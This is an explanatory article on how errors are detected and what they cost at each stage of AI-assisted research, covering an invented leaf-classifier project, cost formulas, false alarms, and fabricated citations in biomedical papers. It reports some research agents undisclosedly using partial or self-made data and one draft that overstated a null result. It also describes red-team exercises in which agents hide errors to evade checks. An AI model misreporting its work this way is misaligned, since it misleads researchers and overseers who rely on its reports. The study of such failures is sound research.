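# How easily errors are found, and what they cost, at each stage of AI-assisted research

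## AI-assisted research, its stages and its errors

AI-assisted research is scientific work in which an AI system does part of a researcher's job, such as searching the literature, proposing a hypothesis, writing and running an experiment, analysing the data or drafting the paper. Most of these systems are built on large language models (LLMs), which learn from vast amounts of text and produce prose and code on request. Some LLM systems also have tools, such as web search and a program that executes code, and work in a loop, choosing each step after seeing the result of the last. A system of this kind that plans and carries out several steps of a study is called a research agent. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents, which choose the next action themselves within at least one stage of the work, from ordinary prompting, in which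 a person directs every step.

The research pipeline is the sequence of stages from literature search to finished paper. Mistakes can occur at any stage, with or without AI. Some are noticed within seconds and do no harm, but others go unnoticed while all the later work is built on them.

### A small project from start to finish

In an invented project, a research agent receives a single instruction, to find a better way to train a classifier, a program that in this case sorts photographs of leaves into healthy and diseased. The classifier learns from photographs that people have already labelled, and then labels new ones.

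The agent starts with the literature. Several papers report that image classifiers learn better when they are trained on easy examples first and hard ones later, but none of the papers it finds has tried this on leaves. The agent hypothesizes that easy-to-hard training will raise the share of leaf photographs that the classifier labels correctly. It then writes code that trains one classifier in the usual random order (the baseline for comparison) and another in easy-to-hard order. Training involves chance, so the code repeats each version five times and saves ten scores. In the analysis, the agent averages the scores and finds that the new method is correct 91% of the time and the baseline 89%. In its paper, the agent claims that easy-to-hard training improves the detection of leaf disease.

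| Stage | Receives | Hands on | What could go wrong in the leaf project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature search | A topic | Sources, with notes on them | The notes credit a paper with a gain it never reported |
| Hypothesis | Sources and notes | A testable statement and a plan | Somebody tested the same idea years ago under another name |
| Experiment | The plan | Code and raw data | The baseline trains for half as long as the new method |
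| Data analysis | Raw data | Results: averages, comparisons, figures | Two points of difference are within the range of chance, and the agent treats them as an improvement |
| Paper | Results, notes and sources | Claims | The abstract speaks of crops in general, and the photographs show only tomato plants |

Real systems pass their work along in much the same way, often as plain files. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts at autonomous research, describes six agent modules that share a folder. One module writes down an idea, another turns it into a detailed plan with step-by-step tasks, and a coding agent carries out the plan. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system built by the company Sakana AI with university partners. The system takes notes after each experiment, much like a laboratory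 journal, and later uses its notes and plots to fill in a blank conference template section by section. If a note misdescribes an experiment, the paper will probably repeat the error unless a later step goes back to the code.

Researchers divide AI-assisted research into stages differently. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) lists four: hypothesis generation, experiment execution, paper writing and peer review. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) also covers revision, posters and social media. It reports that reliability depends heavily on the stage, with AI doing well on structured tasks that draw on retrieved sources or tools, and poorly on new ideas, research-level experiments and scientific judgment. When studying errors, it helps to separate the experiment from the analysis of its data, because anyone can redo a wrong analysis if the data are sound,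 but a faulty experiment has to be run again.

### Who does the work and who looks at it

In the simplest arrangement, a scientist uses the AI system for single steps, such as summarising a paper or writing a script that merges three data files, and decides what to do with the output. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found that scientists use general language models for analysis, coding and manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions within their own field. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. (All three have ties to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.) Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. The scientists followed up on the output of about a third of their requests, for example by asking ChatGPT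 to clarify, check or revise it. They may have checked some of the other outputs outside the chat, by running a script or opening a cited paper, but chat records alone don't show how often.

An agent with human checkpoints carries out several steps before a person checks its work. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide for mathematics and machine learning, describes an agent that draws up a plan and then runs experiments in a loop, without waiting for a person between them. In each round, it implements an approach, evaluates it, analyses the outcome, and updates a report and a to-do list. The researcher reads the report from time to time and changes the plan. One weakness, according to the guide, is that the agent may follow an unproductive direction for too long, especially when the plan lacks detail. Other systems stop for human review at fixed points. In Carl and Zochi, two systems that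 Luo and colleagues describe, human experts must verify the output before experiments begin, before writing begins, and when the paper is done.

Laboratory tests can also serve as a checkpoint, and their results don't depend on how convincing a hypothesis sounds. Co-Scientist, an agent from Google DeepMind, takes a problem from a scientist and returns ranked hypotheses, which people then test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a search for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two candidates and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs showed a benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the fibrosis. This is one favourable case reported by the company that built the agent, so it is weak evidence of how often the agent is right.

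In the third arrangement, the agent does the research from start to finish. The newest well-documented example is *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026). Fujimura set only a broad area, in a sentence or two: societal problems that open data can help to study. Over five runs, a coding agent wrote 77 candidate questions, chose one per run, carried out the studies on a laptop and wrote five papers, on subjects such as tree cover, wetlands and temperature forecasts. A second model criticised the leading candidates in each run. A third, from another company, re-ran each study from its records and reviewed the draft, which the agent then revised. The logs contain no research advice from a person.

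Research described as "end to end" can still involve people, and it matters where they intervene. The AI Scientist became known for a paper that scored above the average acceptance threshold at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference. People had filtered its outputs at each stage before submitting three papers, and Lu and colleagues report that one criterion was whether the code correctly implemented the idea and ran without errors. They did not alter the papers, but their filtering was an error check, so the three papers cannot show how often the unfiltered system goes wrong. Partly for this reason, Fujimura reports every run of the evaluation, though five runs is a small sample.

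Researchers classify the autonomy of the same systems differently. Luo and colleagues list The AI Scientist as fully automated in generating hypotheses, running experiments and writing papers. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), which ranks systems on five levels from human research to AI-autonomous research, puts it at the middle level, "Human-Verified, AI-Executed". Luo and colleagues classify systems by who does the work, while *AutoResearch AI* classifies them by who has the authority to accept it. The second criterion is more useful for errors, because a system that runs every stage alone may have a careful reader at the end or no reader at all.

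### What counts as an error

An error here is anything, at any stage of the research, that is wrong or that misreports the work. Examples include a wrong fact in the literature notes, an experiment whose design cannot answer the question, a bug in the code, an inference that the data do not support, and a sentence in the paper that does not match what the agent did.

A negative result is not an error. If easy-to-hard training turns out to do nothing for leaf photographs and the paper reports this plainly, the research has worked. The AI Scientist's successful workshop paper reported a negative result, and two of the five main results in Fujimura's series were negative or null. One of those two was misreported in its first draft. The agent had asked whether numerical summaries of satellite images, called embeddings, help to match wetlands with similar water conditions. In a planned control,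 it shuffled the embeddings so that they carried no real information, and the shuffled version changed the outcome as much as the real one. The draft's abstract erred by presenting a gain from the embeddings anyway, without applying a rule that the agent had written down before it saw the results. After the AI reviewer objected, the agent kept the same data but rewrote the main result to say that the study had not established a gain from the embeddings.

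Researchers can also disagree over method without either being in error. One might score the leaf classifier by the share of all photographs it labels correctly, another by the share of diseased leaves it detects, and both can defend the choice. The choice becomes an error when the paper conceals it or describes a different one. Luo and colleagues found that two systems they tested sometimes made up their own synthetic datasets, or used only part of the data they had received, without disclosing this in the paper. Using part of the data may be sensible, but readers who believe that the score covers all of it have been misled. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, an older blog post on machine learning in science, points out that a failed replication does not prove that the first study contained a mistake.

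Luo and colleagues looked for deliberate deception in how AI systems choose metrics, the measures by which a study scores success. They found no evidence that the systems reported favourable metrics on purpose, but the systems did choose arbitrarily, and the order in which the task description listed the metrics could influence their choice. A reader may see the same misleading number whether the cause is deception or honest error. The distinction matters for checking because a check that catches most honest mistakes may catch few errors planted by someone who knows how the check works and can work around it.

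### Crashes and silent errors

The easiest errors to find are those that stop the program. If the agent misspells a file name, the code crashes with an error message, and the agent usually fixes the line and continues. Silent errors are harder to find because the code keeps running and the output looks plausible, so nothing prompts anyone to check.

Data leakage is the standard example. Machine learning researchers train a model on part of their data and hold back the rest to test how well it handles cases it has not seen. Leakage occurs when information from the test data influences the model's training or development. If the leaf collection contains several photographs of each leaf and the agent splits the photographs at random, many leaves will appear in both the training and test data. The classifier's score then goes up because it can recognise leaves from its training, and the program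 runs without an error message. This mistake is common. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* reports about 650 affected papers in 30 disciplines. The same post notes that reviewing code is not part of a peer reviewer's job, so peer review rarely uncovers coding errors.

Silent errors can be trivial. In three of Fujimura's five runs, after the software had automatically condensed the agent's conversation, the agent mistook an old message for a new one and gave itself up to 260 extra seconds. Nothing crashed, but the agent's own timeline now contained a wrong entry. In one run the agent noticed the entry and withdrew it. Fujimura relied instead on times recorded by a separate agent that supervised the runs.

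Such second records often make a silent error visible. A trace log records what an agent did, including its commands, their outputs and its failed attempts. In the leaf project, the paper might include the sentence "we split the data at random", which sounds unobjectionable, while the log and the code show which photographs went into each set. Outsiders often have no log to read. Ding and colleagues found released code for 83% of the 24 working systems they examined, but released execution traces or random seeds (the starting values that let someone repeat a run exactly) for only 38%.

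AI judges, language models that grade work against written criteria, now do much of the reading. They differ in what material they receive. Lu and colleagues' Automated Reviewer writes five reviews of a paper and combines them into a decision to accept or reject. Lu and colleagues validated it by comparing its decisions with those of human conference reviewers, which measures agreement about acceptance but not how many errors it finds. The reviewer in Fujimura's system had the plans, code and records as well as the draft, and could recompute the numbers. It reproduced them in all five runs, and its main objections were to how they were interpreted in the drafts.

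### Who finds the error, and when

Checking AI output takes time. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, set groups of coding agents to work on problems in optimization theory and physical science. Within weeks they had more notes, drafts and proofs than they could read, and they estimate that a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but most of the material remains unchecked. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists by Codreanu and colleagues, in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead Co-Scientist, told Google DeepMind that one invented claim on the tenth page of an output can invalidate all of it.

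How much work an error spoils also depends on when somebody finds it. If the agent notices the repeated leaves before training starts, it corrects one line of code, splits the photographs again by leaf, and loses a few minutes. If a reviewer notices them in the finished paper, the training runs, the analysis and most of the text have to be redone. If nobody notices, another group may adopt easy-to-hard training for its own plant studies, and another agent may find the paper in its literature search and build its next hypothesis on it. So for each kind of error, it matters whether a check finds it, how late, who or what finds it, and how much work it has spoiled by then.

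## How detectability and cost are measured

### The expected cost of an error

A short formula combines how often an error occurs, how often a check finds it and how much work it spoils. Let r be the error rate, the share of projects that contain a given kind of error. Let d be the detection rate, the share of those errors that a check finds. An error costs c if the check catches it and C if the check misses it. The expected cost per project is then

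r × [d × c + (1 − d) × C].

The numbers below are invented. They compare a poor hypothesis, such as an idea somebody has already tested, with an error in data analysis.

| | Hypothesis error | Analysis error |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate r | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Detection rate d | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Cost if caught, c | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Cost if missed, C | 20 hours | 400 hours |
| Expected cost per project | 3.15 hours | 32.06 hours |
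| Saving if d rises by 0.3 | 1.71 hours | 11.91 hours |

The expected cost of the hypothesis error is 0.30 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 20) = 3.15, and that of the analysis error is 0.10 × (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 400) = 32.06. The analysis error is a third as common, but its expected cost is about ten times as high because it usually escapes detection and other people build on the result.

A further check is worth running when the time it saves, r × (gain in d) × (C − c), exceeds the time needed to run it and clear up its false alarms. Suppose the check takes 2 hours and wrongly flags a quarter of correct work, and each false alarm takes another 2 hours to clear up. For hypotheses, the false alarms add an average of 0.70 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.35 hours. The check then takes 2.35 hours and saves 1.71, so it isn't worth running. For analyses, it takes 2.45 hours and saves 11.91, so it is worth running.

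That conclusion depends heavily on C, which is usually the hardest of the four quantities to know. If a missed analysis error wasted 40 hours instead of 400, the further check would save only 1.11 hours, less time than it takes. The check breaks even when a missed error wastes about 85 hours.

Averages can also understate the expected cost, because the errors that are hardest to find may cost the most. Suppose half of the analysis errors cost 10 hours each if missed and the check finds 40% of them, while the other half cost 790 hours each and the check finds none. The average detection rate and cost of a miss are still 20% and 400 hours, but the expected cost rises from 32.06 to 39.86 hours.

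### False alarms and base rates

How far to trust a flag depends on the base rate, which is how common errors are. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 papers are flawed, and that a check flags 75% of the flawed papers (its sensitivity, or detection rate) and passes 75% of the sound ones (its specificity). It flags 75 flawed papers and 225 sound ones, so only 25% of its flags are right. An editor who rejected every flagged paper would reject three sound papers for each flawed one. A pass is more reliable, since only 25 of the 700 papers that pass are flawed.

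The reverse holds when most papers are flawed. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed a benchmark in which nine research agents each attempted fifteen open research problems and an AI judge audited the resulting papers for integrity. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed. If the judge is right that 84% of the papers are flawed, 94% of the same 75% check's flags would be correct, but nearly two thirds of the papers it passed would also be flawed. An editor would learn little from a flag beyond what the base rate already suggested, and could take little reassurance from a pass.

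The 84% figure is uncertain. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different model in different software regrade 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many. The problems were also open research questions, and agents may make fewer errors on routine work. Applying a published accuracy figure elsewhere requires knowing the mix of sound and flawed work on which it was measured. Luo and colleagues report 74% accuracy for an AI auditor that reads logs and code as well as the paper, but a journal could not work out from this figure alone how many of the auditor's flags would be right.

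Some checks can confirm that work is correct but cannot show that it is wrong, so a result they fail to confirm is not necessarily an error. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that tries to trace each number in a paper to the agent's result files. Human annotators could trace most of the numbers that the program could not confirm (57% in one sample and 72% in another), so treating "not verified" as "false" would have produced more false alarms than correct flags.

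### Checks that miss the same errors

A second check helps less than its detection rate suggests if it misses the same errors as the first. If two checks each miss 40% of errors and their misses are independent, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of errors get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 40% still get past both. For the invented analysis error above, the expected cost is 16.18 hours with one such check. Adding an independent second check lowers it to 6.65 hours, while adding one that misses the same errors doesn't change it.

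Some errors are also harder to find than others, which alone is enough to make reviewers miss many of the same ones. Two reviewers who have never met and use different methods can both see an obvious bug and may both miss a subtle one.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute expect AI systems to have more of these shared blind spots than people do, because AI agents may share training data, training methods and even weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's output. Their subject is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. The same problem arises when people combine evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all support the safety of a new model and all assume the same theory of how such models work. Someone who counts them as ten independent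 findings will be far too confident, even if none of the papers contains a mistake. The paper doesn't measure the overlap, so 16% and 40% remain a best case for unrelated checks and a worst case. Most real pairs probably fall somewhere between.

### Ways to measure a detection rate

A detection rate is the number of errors a check found divided by the number that were there. The total is hard to determine because nobody has a list of the errors that everyone missed. Researchers have four main ways to work around this, each with its own bias.

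| Method | What researchers do | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Plant known errors and count how many the check finds | Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and reviewers who expect a test may read more carefully |
| Expert audit | Have specialists examine a sample, and treat their findings as the truth | Errors that the specialists miss count as correct work |
| Re-execution | Run the code again and compare the results | A faulty program gives the same wrong answer twice |
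| Retrospective cases | Collect errors that came to light later, and ask which check would have caught them | The collection contains only errors that somebody eventually found |

The last three methods overstate a check's detection rate when some errors remain undiscovered. Suppose a set of papers contains 100 errors, and a check finds 30 of them. Experts then find 60, including those 30. The measured detection rate is 50%, but the true rate is 30%. Agreement between two experts doesn't remove the problem, since both may have missed the same errors.

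The overlap between two reviewers' lists of errors can give a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. If one reviewer finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the reviewers have found 16, so about 4 remain. The estimate assumes that the reviewers miss errors independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low, so it is least reliable when many errors are hard for everyone to see.

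Seeding errors avoids the problem of the unknown total, because the researchers know what they planted, but the planted errors may not resemble the ones that agents really make. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. This would measure detection of errors designed to escape notice, and ordinary mistakes could be easier or harder to find. They also suggest using research that was finished after a model's training data ends. The researchers would then know the results, which would not be in the model's training data, and the errors along the way would be natural.

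A known truth also helps to measure the error rate r. Luo and colleagues invented a task in which a program must learn a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. Because the task was new, no AI system could have memorised it from the internet. To find out whether research agents let test data leak into training, they reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would then agree with only 80% or 70% of the labels, and a clearly higher score would point to leakage. They found no leakage in the two systems they tested. The design isolates one kind of error, but the task is much simpler than most research.

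### What makes an error easy to find

An error is easiest to find when the work can be compared with an outside standard of truth, the comparison is quick, and few answers are defensible. A wrong sum meets all three conditions. A claim that the leaf classifier will work on other crops can be tested by photographing those crops, but the answer may take a season. The question of whether leaf disease was worth studying has many defensible answers, and no experiment can settle it.

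In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds on similar grounds. In "number-go-up" work, the main question is whether a clear quantitative measure improved. In "normal science", such as biology or physics, people have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what it means, but new data and formal methods such as mathematical proof constrain their judgement. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue, because no test is available when they need to decide.

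Carlsmith thinks people are good at evaluating normal science and much worse at evaluating conceptual work. He points out that the sciences have made clear progress with wide agreement among experts, while disagreement in philosophy and politics persists. He finds the same pattern within science. Neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments, so errors in both fields are harder to settle. The distinction depends on how a claim can be tested, not on how much thought went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because it made predictions that others could check.

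Carlsmith bases a plan for automating alignment research on this ranking. He proposes that people first automate the empirical part, where they can recognise good work, and then use the automated researchers to improve the methods for evaluating the rest. One experiment he suggests would test whether people can get reliable answers from an AI system on a subject they cannot judge themselves. It would keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, and physicists from other fields would then try to reproduce those results with the model's help. Carlsmith is tentative about the ranking. He notes that AI systems already seem decent at philosophy, and that conceptual work might even prove easier to automate because it doesn't require waiting for experiments.

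Bowkis and colleagues cite Carlsmith's essay among the plans that inspired the one they criticise, though they do not answer it point by point. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which do not. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, and they find these inside work that looks empirical. An agent that tests a model for dangerous behaviour can run its code without errors and still make a bad decision about which behaviours to look for, how to build the test, how to read the transcripts or which results to present.

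They also expect AI errors to be harder to notice than human ones. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice, and some of those that remain may be ones no human colleague would make. In their example, an agent tests whether a model behaves well when it does not know it is being tested, but saves the test in a file whose name reveals its purpose. A reviewer used to human work might never look at the file name.

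Part of the disagreement is about what happens after a mistake gets through. In most fields, later experiments expose earlier errors, which is why Carlsmith is confident in normal science. Bowkis and colleagues agree that this happens in fields like physics, although physicists believed for much of the nineteenth century in an ether that carried light waves. They think alignment research can't rely on the same process, because a mistaken judgement that a powerful system is safe could cause harm before anyone corrects it. Carlsmith similarly argues that a failed attempt to improve a model's abilities usually wastes a training run, while an error in the case for a model's safety may leave no second attempt. In the formula, C can be enormous even where d is fairly high.

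Neither work measures detection rates, so the comparison rests on argument and history. Carlsmith's ranking is plausible for whole fields, but Bowkis and colleagues are right that it is too coarse for the steps of a single project. This is true even of number-go-up work. Anyone can confirm that the leaf classifier's score rose from 89% to 91%, but it takes more work to tell whether the rise came from a better method or from data leakage.

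### What irreproducible research costs

Biology, a normal science in Carlsmith's sense, has the best-known estimate of what unreliable research costs. In *The Economics of Reproducibility in Preclinical Research*, Freedman, Cockburn and Simcoe (2015) estimated that the United States spends about $28 billion a year on preclinical work that others cannot reproduce. Preclinical work is the laboratory and animal research that comes before trials in people.

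Freedman and colleagues started with four causes of irreproducibility: study design, biological materials, laboratory protocols, and data analysis and reporting. From earlier studies they took a low and a high estimate of how common each cause is. One experiment can have several of these problems, and nobody knew how often this happens. The total could therefore be as low as 18%, the largest of the low estimates, if the causes overlap completely, or as high as 88.5%, the sum of the high estimates, if they never overlap. They rounded the midpoint, 53.3%, down to 50% and applied it to annual spending of $56.4 billion. The full range would put the cost between about $10 billion and $50 billion.

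Design and materials together account for more than half of the total. Science News, in *Irreproducible life sciences research in U.S. costs $28 billion* (2015), names materials, such as contaminated or misidentified cells, as the largest cause. Freedman and colleagues divided the total according to how common each cause is, so these shares do not show which kind of error is most expensive. The method assumes that every irreproducible study wastes the same amount of money, whatever went wrong, but contaminated cells require a new experiment and a faulty analysis usually does not. Freedman and colleagues also point out that irreproducible work can still yield useful information, so the $28 billion is not all waste.

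Their example of cell lines, populations of cells that laboratories grow for years, fits the formula better because it includes the price of a check. About a quarter of projects that use cell lines apparently work with misidentified or contaminated ones. Buying from a reputable supplier and testing the cells every year costs about $1,000 over a four-year grant of $450,000. If the test catches every mix-up, this spending pays for itself even when a missed mix-up wastes only 1% of the grant, because the expected saving is 0.25 × $4,500 = $1,125. But only a third of laboratories usually test their cells, so the check finds far fewer errors than it could, and the test's detection rate alone would overstate how well laboratories are protected.

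Broader quality control is less clearly worth its cost. Freedman and colleagues cite an estimate from clinical research that mandatory quality control adds 15% to 25% to costs, which would be roughly $8 billion to $14 billion a year on spending of $56.4 billion. They calculate that recovering half of the irreproducible spending would save $14 billion, so at the upper end the direct savings would barely cover the checks. Their case that the benefits far outweigh the cost therefore depends on later gains, such as faster drug development. Before starting clinical studies, a drug company typically repeats the academic work behind them, which takes 3 to 24 months and costs $500,000 to $2 million per study.

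The dollar figures do not apply to AI-assisted research that runs entirely on computers. Repeating one of Fujimura's laptop studies costs very little compared with a laboratory replication. The figures are more relevant when an AI system proposes a drug and people test it, because the testing costs the same whether a person or an AI proposed the drug. The finding that much of an error's cost falls on people who did not make it applies to both kinds of research, so a laboratory that counts only its own lost hours will set C too low and check too little.

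### Whether late errors cost more

Software engineers have argued for decades about whether an error becomes more expensive to fix the longer it stays in a system. From the 1970s onwards, Barry Boehm, a pioneer in software economics, reported that the cost rises steeply. According to Boehm and Basili's *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001), fixing a problem after delivery often costs 100 times as much as fixing it during early planning and design, though the ratio is nearer 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems. McConnell's *An Ounce of Prevention* (2001) cites a figure from Boehm and Philip Papaccio of 50 to 200 times for requirements errors that reach users. The usual explanation is that one wrong sentence in the requirements can lead to hundreds of lines of wrong code, as well as tests and manuals that need changing.

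Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, found that most citations for the rule that errors get harder to fix the longer they remain led back to Boehm's 1981 textbook and related works, and that much of the original data was no longer available. They also examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, in which developers logged when each defect arose, when they removed it and how long the removal took. The median time to remove a coding defect was 10 minutes at code review and 16 minutes at acceptance testing, when users try the system. For an error in the requirements, the median rose from 13 minutes at the first review to 24 minutes at system testing. Individual times varied so much that neither increase was statistically distinguishable from chance. Only planning errors showed a clear increase, from 8 minutes at the requirements review to 24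 minutes when developers tested single units of code.

The two sides disagree less than their headline figures suggest. Boehm's largest ratios are for big systems, often after delivery. Menzies and colleagues had no data from after delivery, and their projects were mostly small, with a median team of six. For small systems, Boehm's ratio of 5 to 1 is not far from their factor of three. The findings still conflict for large projects, where Boehm reported a hundredfold increase even before delivery. The newer data can't settle this, partly because all 171 projects used the same method of managing and recording the work, which emphasises early reviews. Two of the four researchers disclose that they worked for the institute that developed the method.

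Both sides also measured the effort of fixing a defect, which is only part of C. A log of repair times might not include the later work that has to be redone, such as the training runs and text that depended on the leaf project's faulty split.

The newer findings give some reason to expect that in AI-assisted computational research, errors found before publication will still take fairly little time to fix. Menzies and colleagues suggest that better programming tools have made late changes easier, and an agent that can repeat a training run overnight makes them easier still. The agent does not shorten the time a person needs to understand the new results, or the wait for a laboratory experiment. Publishing a paper is more like delivering software, since a scientist can correct a paper in an afternoon but can't rerun the experiments of everyone who relied on it. Neither Boehm's figures nor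 the newer ones measure the time lost to published research errors, so the 400 hours in the invented example could be far too high for a paper nobody uses and far too low for one that a whole field adopts.

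## Errors in literature search and hypothesis generation

A research agent starting on a topic collects sources, takes notes on them, decides which ideas are new and picks one to test. Checking its work gets slower and less certain with each step. Anyone can look up whether a source exists, but a weak hypothesis may look fine until somebody runs the experiment.

### Finding sources

The best-known error at this step is a reference to a paper that does not exist. Language models can produce one when they write references from memory, because they generate text that resembles a reference whether or not the paper exists. The quickest check is to search for the title in a database, which takes a person about a minute and a program far less.

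Invented references still get into print. In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues published an audit in *The Lancet* of about 2.5 million biomedical papers that had appeared since January 2023. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, published by Topaz's own school, Columbia Nursing. About one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, a tenfold rise. The widely quoted twelvefold rise is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which was about 4 in 2023 and 51.3 at the end of 2025, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026).

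The team's program looked up each reference by its PubMed identifier, which points to one record in a large database of biomedical papers, and compared that record with the details in the citing paper. If they didn't match, the program searched four databases for the cited title and counted the reference as fabricated only if none of them had it. This caution was necessary because only about one in 24,000 of the references checked was fabricated. A program that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 genuine references would have raised over 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the number of fabricated references. The team estimated that 91% of its program's flags were correct.

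Nobody knows how many fabricated references the program missed. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the team did not estimate a detection rate and excluded more than 28 million references that had no PubMed identifier. The team also could not determine who or what invented the references. The sharp rise began in mid-2024, which fits the spread of language models, but paper mills, which sell manuscripts to authors, may account for part of it.

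*Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that publishers had retracted or corrected about 45 of the papers with fake references (1.6%), but none of the retractions was for the fake references and none of the corrections dealt with them. This explains why press accounts seem to disagree about corrections. Columbia Nursing reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, while CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* reports that nobody had corrected or retracted any of the mistakes.

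These errors survive mainly because few people look for them. Topaz told CBS News that an AI writing app had put a fake citation into one of his papers, and that the citation got through several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it. Fake citations of this kind fit the topic, follow the right format and often name real researchers, so a reader who only skims the reference list has no reason to suspect them. Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Nature that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month because of fake references. She starts with plagiarism-detection software, which flags references that only partly match published ones. This check works well, but like the cell-line tests that most laboratories skip, it gives poor protection because few people use it.

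A fake reference that goes unnoticed usually does little damage. Of the 2,810 affected papers, 91% contained only one or two. The damage is greater when a paper's argument depends on the fake references, as in a 2025 paper on a surgical technique in which 18 of 30 references did not exist. The affected papers also include 79 systematic reviews, which doctors use to write treatment guidelines. Two former journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, want journals to retract any paper with an invented reference. Topaz says in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that a correction may be enough when the reference is incidental. His rule matches the response to the damage, but even an incidental fake is a reason to read the rest of the paper closely, because it shows that the authors cited something they had not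 read.

Research agents can avoid most invented references by citing only what they have retrieved. *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes research proposals and must attach a database identifier to its claims about earlier work. The identifier shows that the cited paper exists, but not that it supports the claim.

### Summarising sources

The typical error in an agent's notes is a real paper cited for a claim it does not contain. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations are a bigger problem than invented ones. "We are far from being able to even detect them," he said. The easiest check is for someone who understands the paper to open it and find the passage, which takes minutes instead of seconds.

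We have little good data on how often agents make this mistake. Topaz and colleagues cite earlier reviews in which about a quarter of references in medical journal articles contained errors, but we can't tell from that figure how many misrepresented a finding and how many merely had a wrong page number. Still, human authors seem to set a low standard for comparison.

In two systems for generating research ideas, the part that writes the hypothesis works from shortened versions of papers, so it is poorly placed to notice when those versions are wrong. The agent in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) generated ideas after seeing the titles and abstracts of ten papers at a time, and abstracts often leave out the conditions under which a method failed. In Liu and colleagues' system, whole papers are too long to give to each component that develops the idea,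 so a separate component reads the full text and answers the others' questions. The system has full text for only 60% of the 4.7 million papers in its database.

In the leaf project, the notes might include a five-point gain from easy-to-hard training but omit that the original paper found it only on very small datasets. If nobody notices, the agent runs an experiment on a method that had little chance of helping, and the false statement may end up in the introduction of its paper. Checking every note would take hours, but checking the two or three on which the hypothesis depends takes perhaps half an hour and prevents most of the damage.

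### Judging novelty

An agent can present an idea as new when somebody has already published it. A literature search takes the least effort of any check, but it easily misses earlier work that describes the same idea in different words. A dependable check needs an expert in the field who has time to look for the earlier work.

Even experts miss reused ideas if they are not looking for them. Si and colleagues asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one research idea each. An AI agent they built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, produced ideas on the same topics. Seventy-nine experts, including some who had written ideas, rated the proposals without knowing who or what had written them, and gave the AI ideas significantly higher scores for novelty.

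Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, then asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents had copied earlier work and to find the source. The 50 documents included 36 new proposals from a slightly cheaper version of Si and colleagues' agent, four proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten showcased papers by The AI Scientist. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A score of 4 meant that a significant part of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit.

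The experts gave 18 of the 50 documents (36%) a score of 4 or 5. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the supposed sources' authors, and after their replies 12 documents (24%) still had such a score. Some of the other authors could not be reached, so the 36% includes unresolved claims. Five of the 12 confirmed cases were among the 14 showcased examples, which their developers had presumably picked because they looked good.

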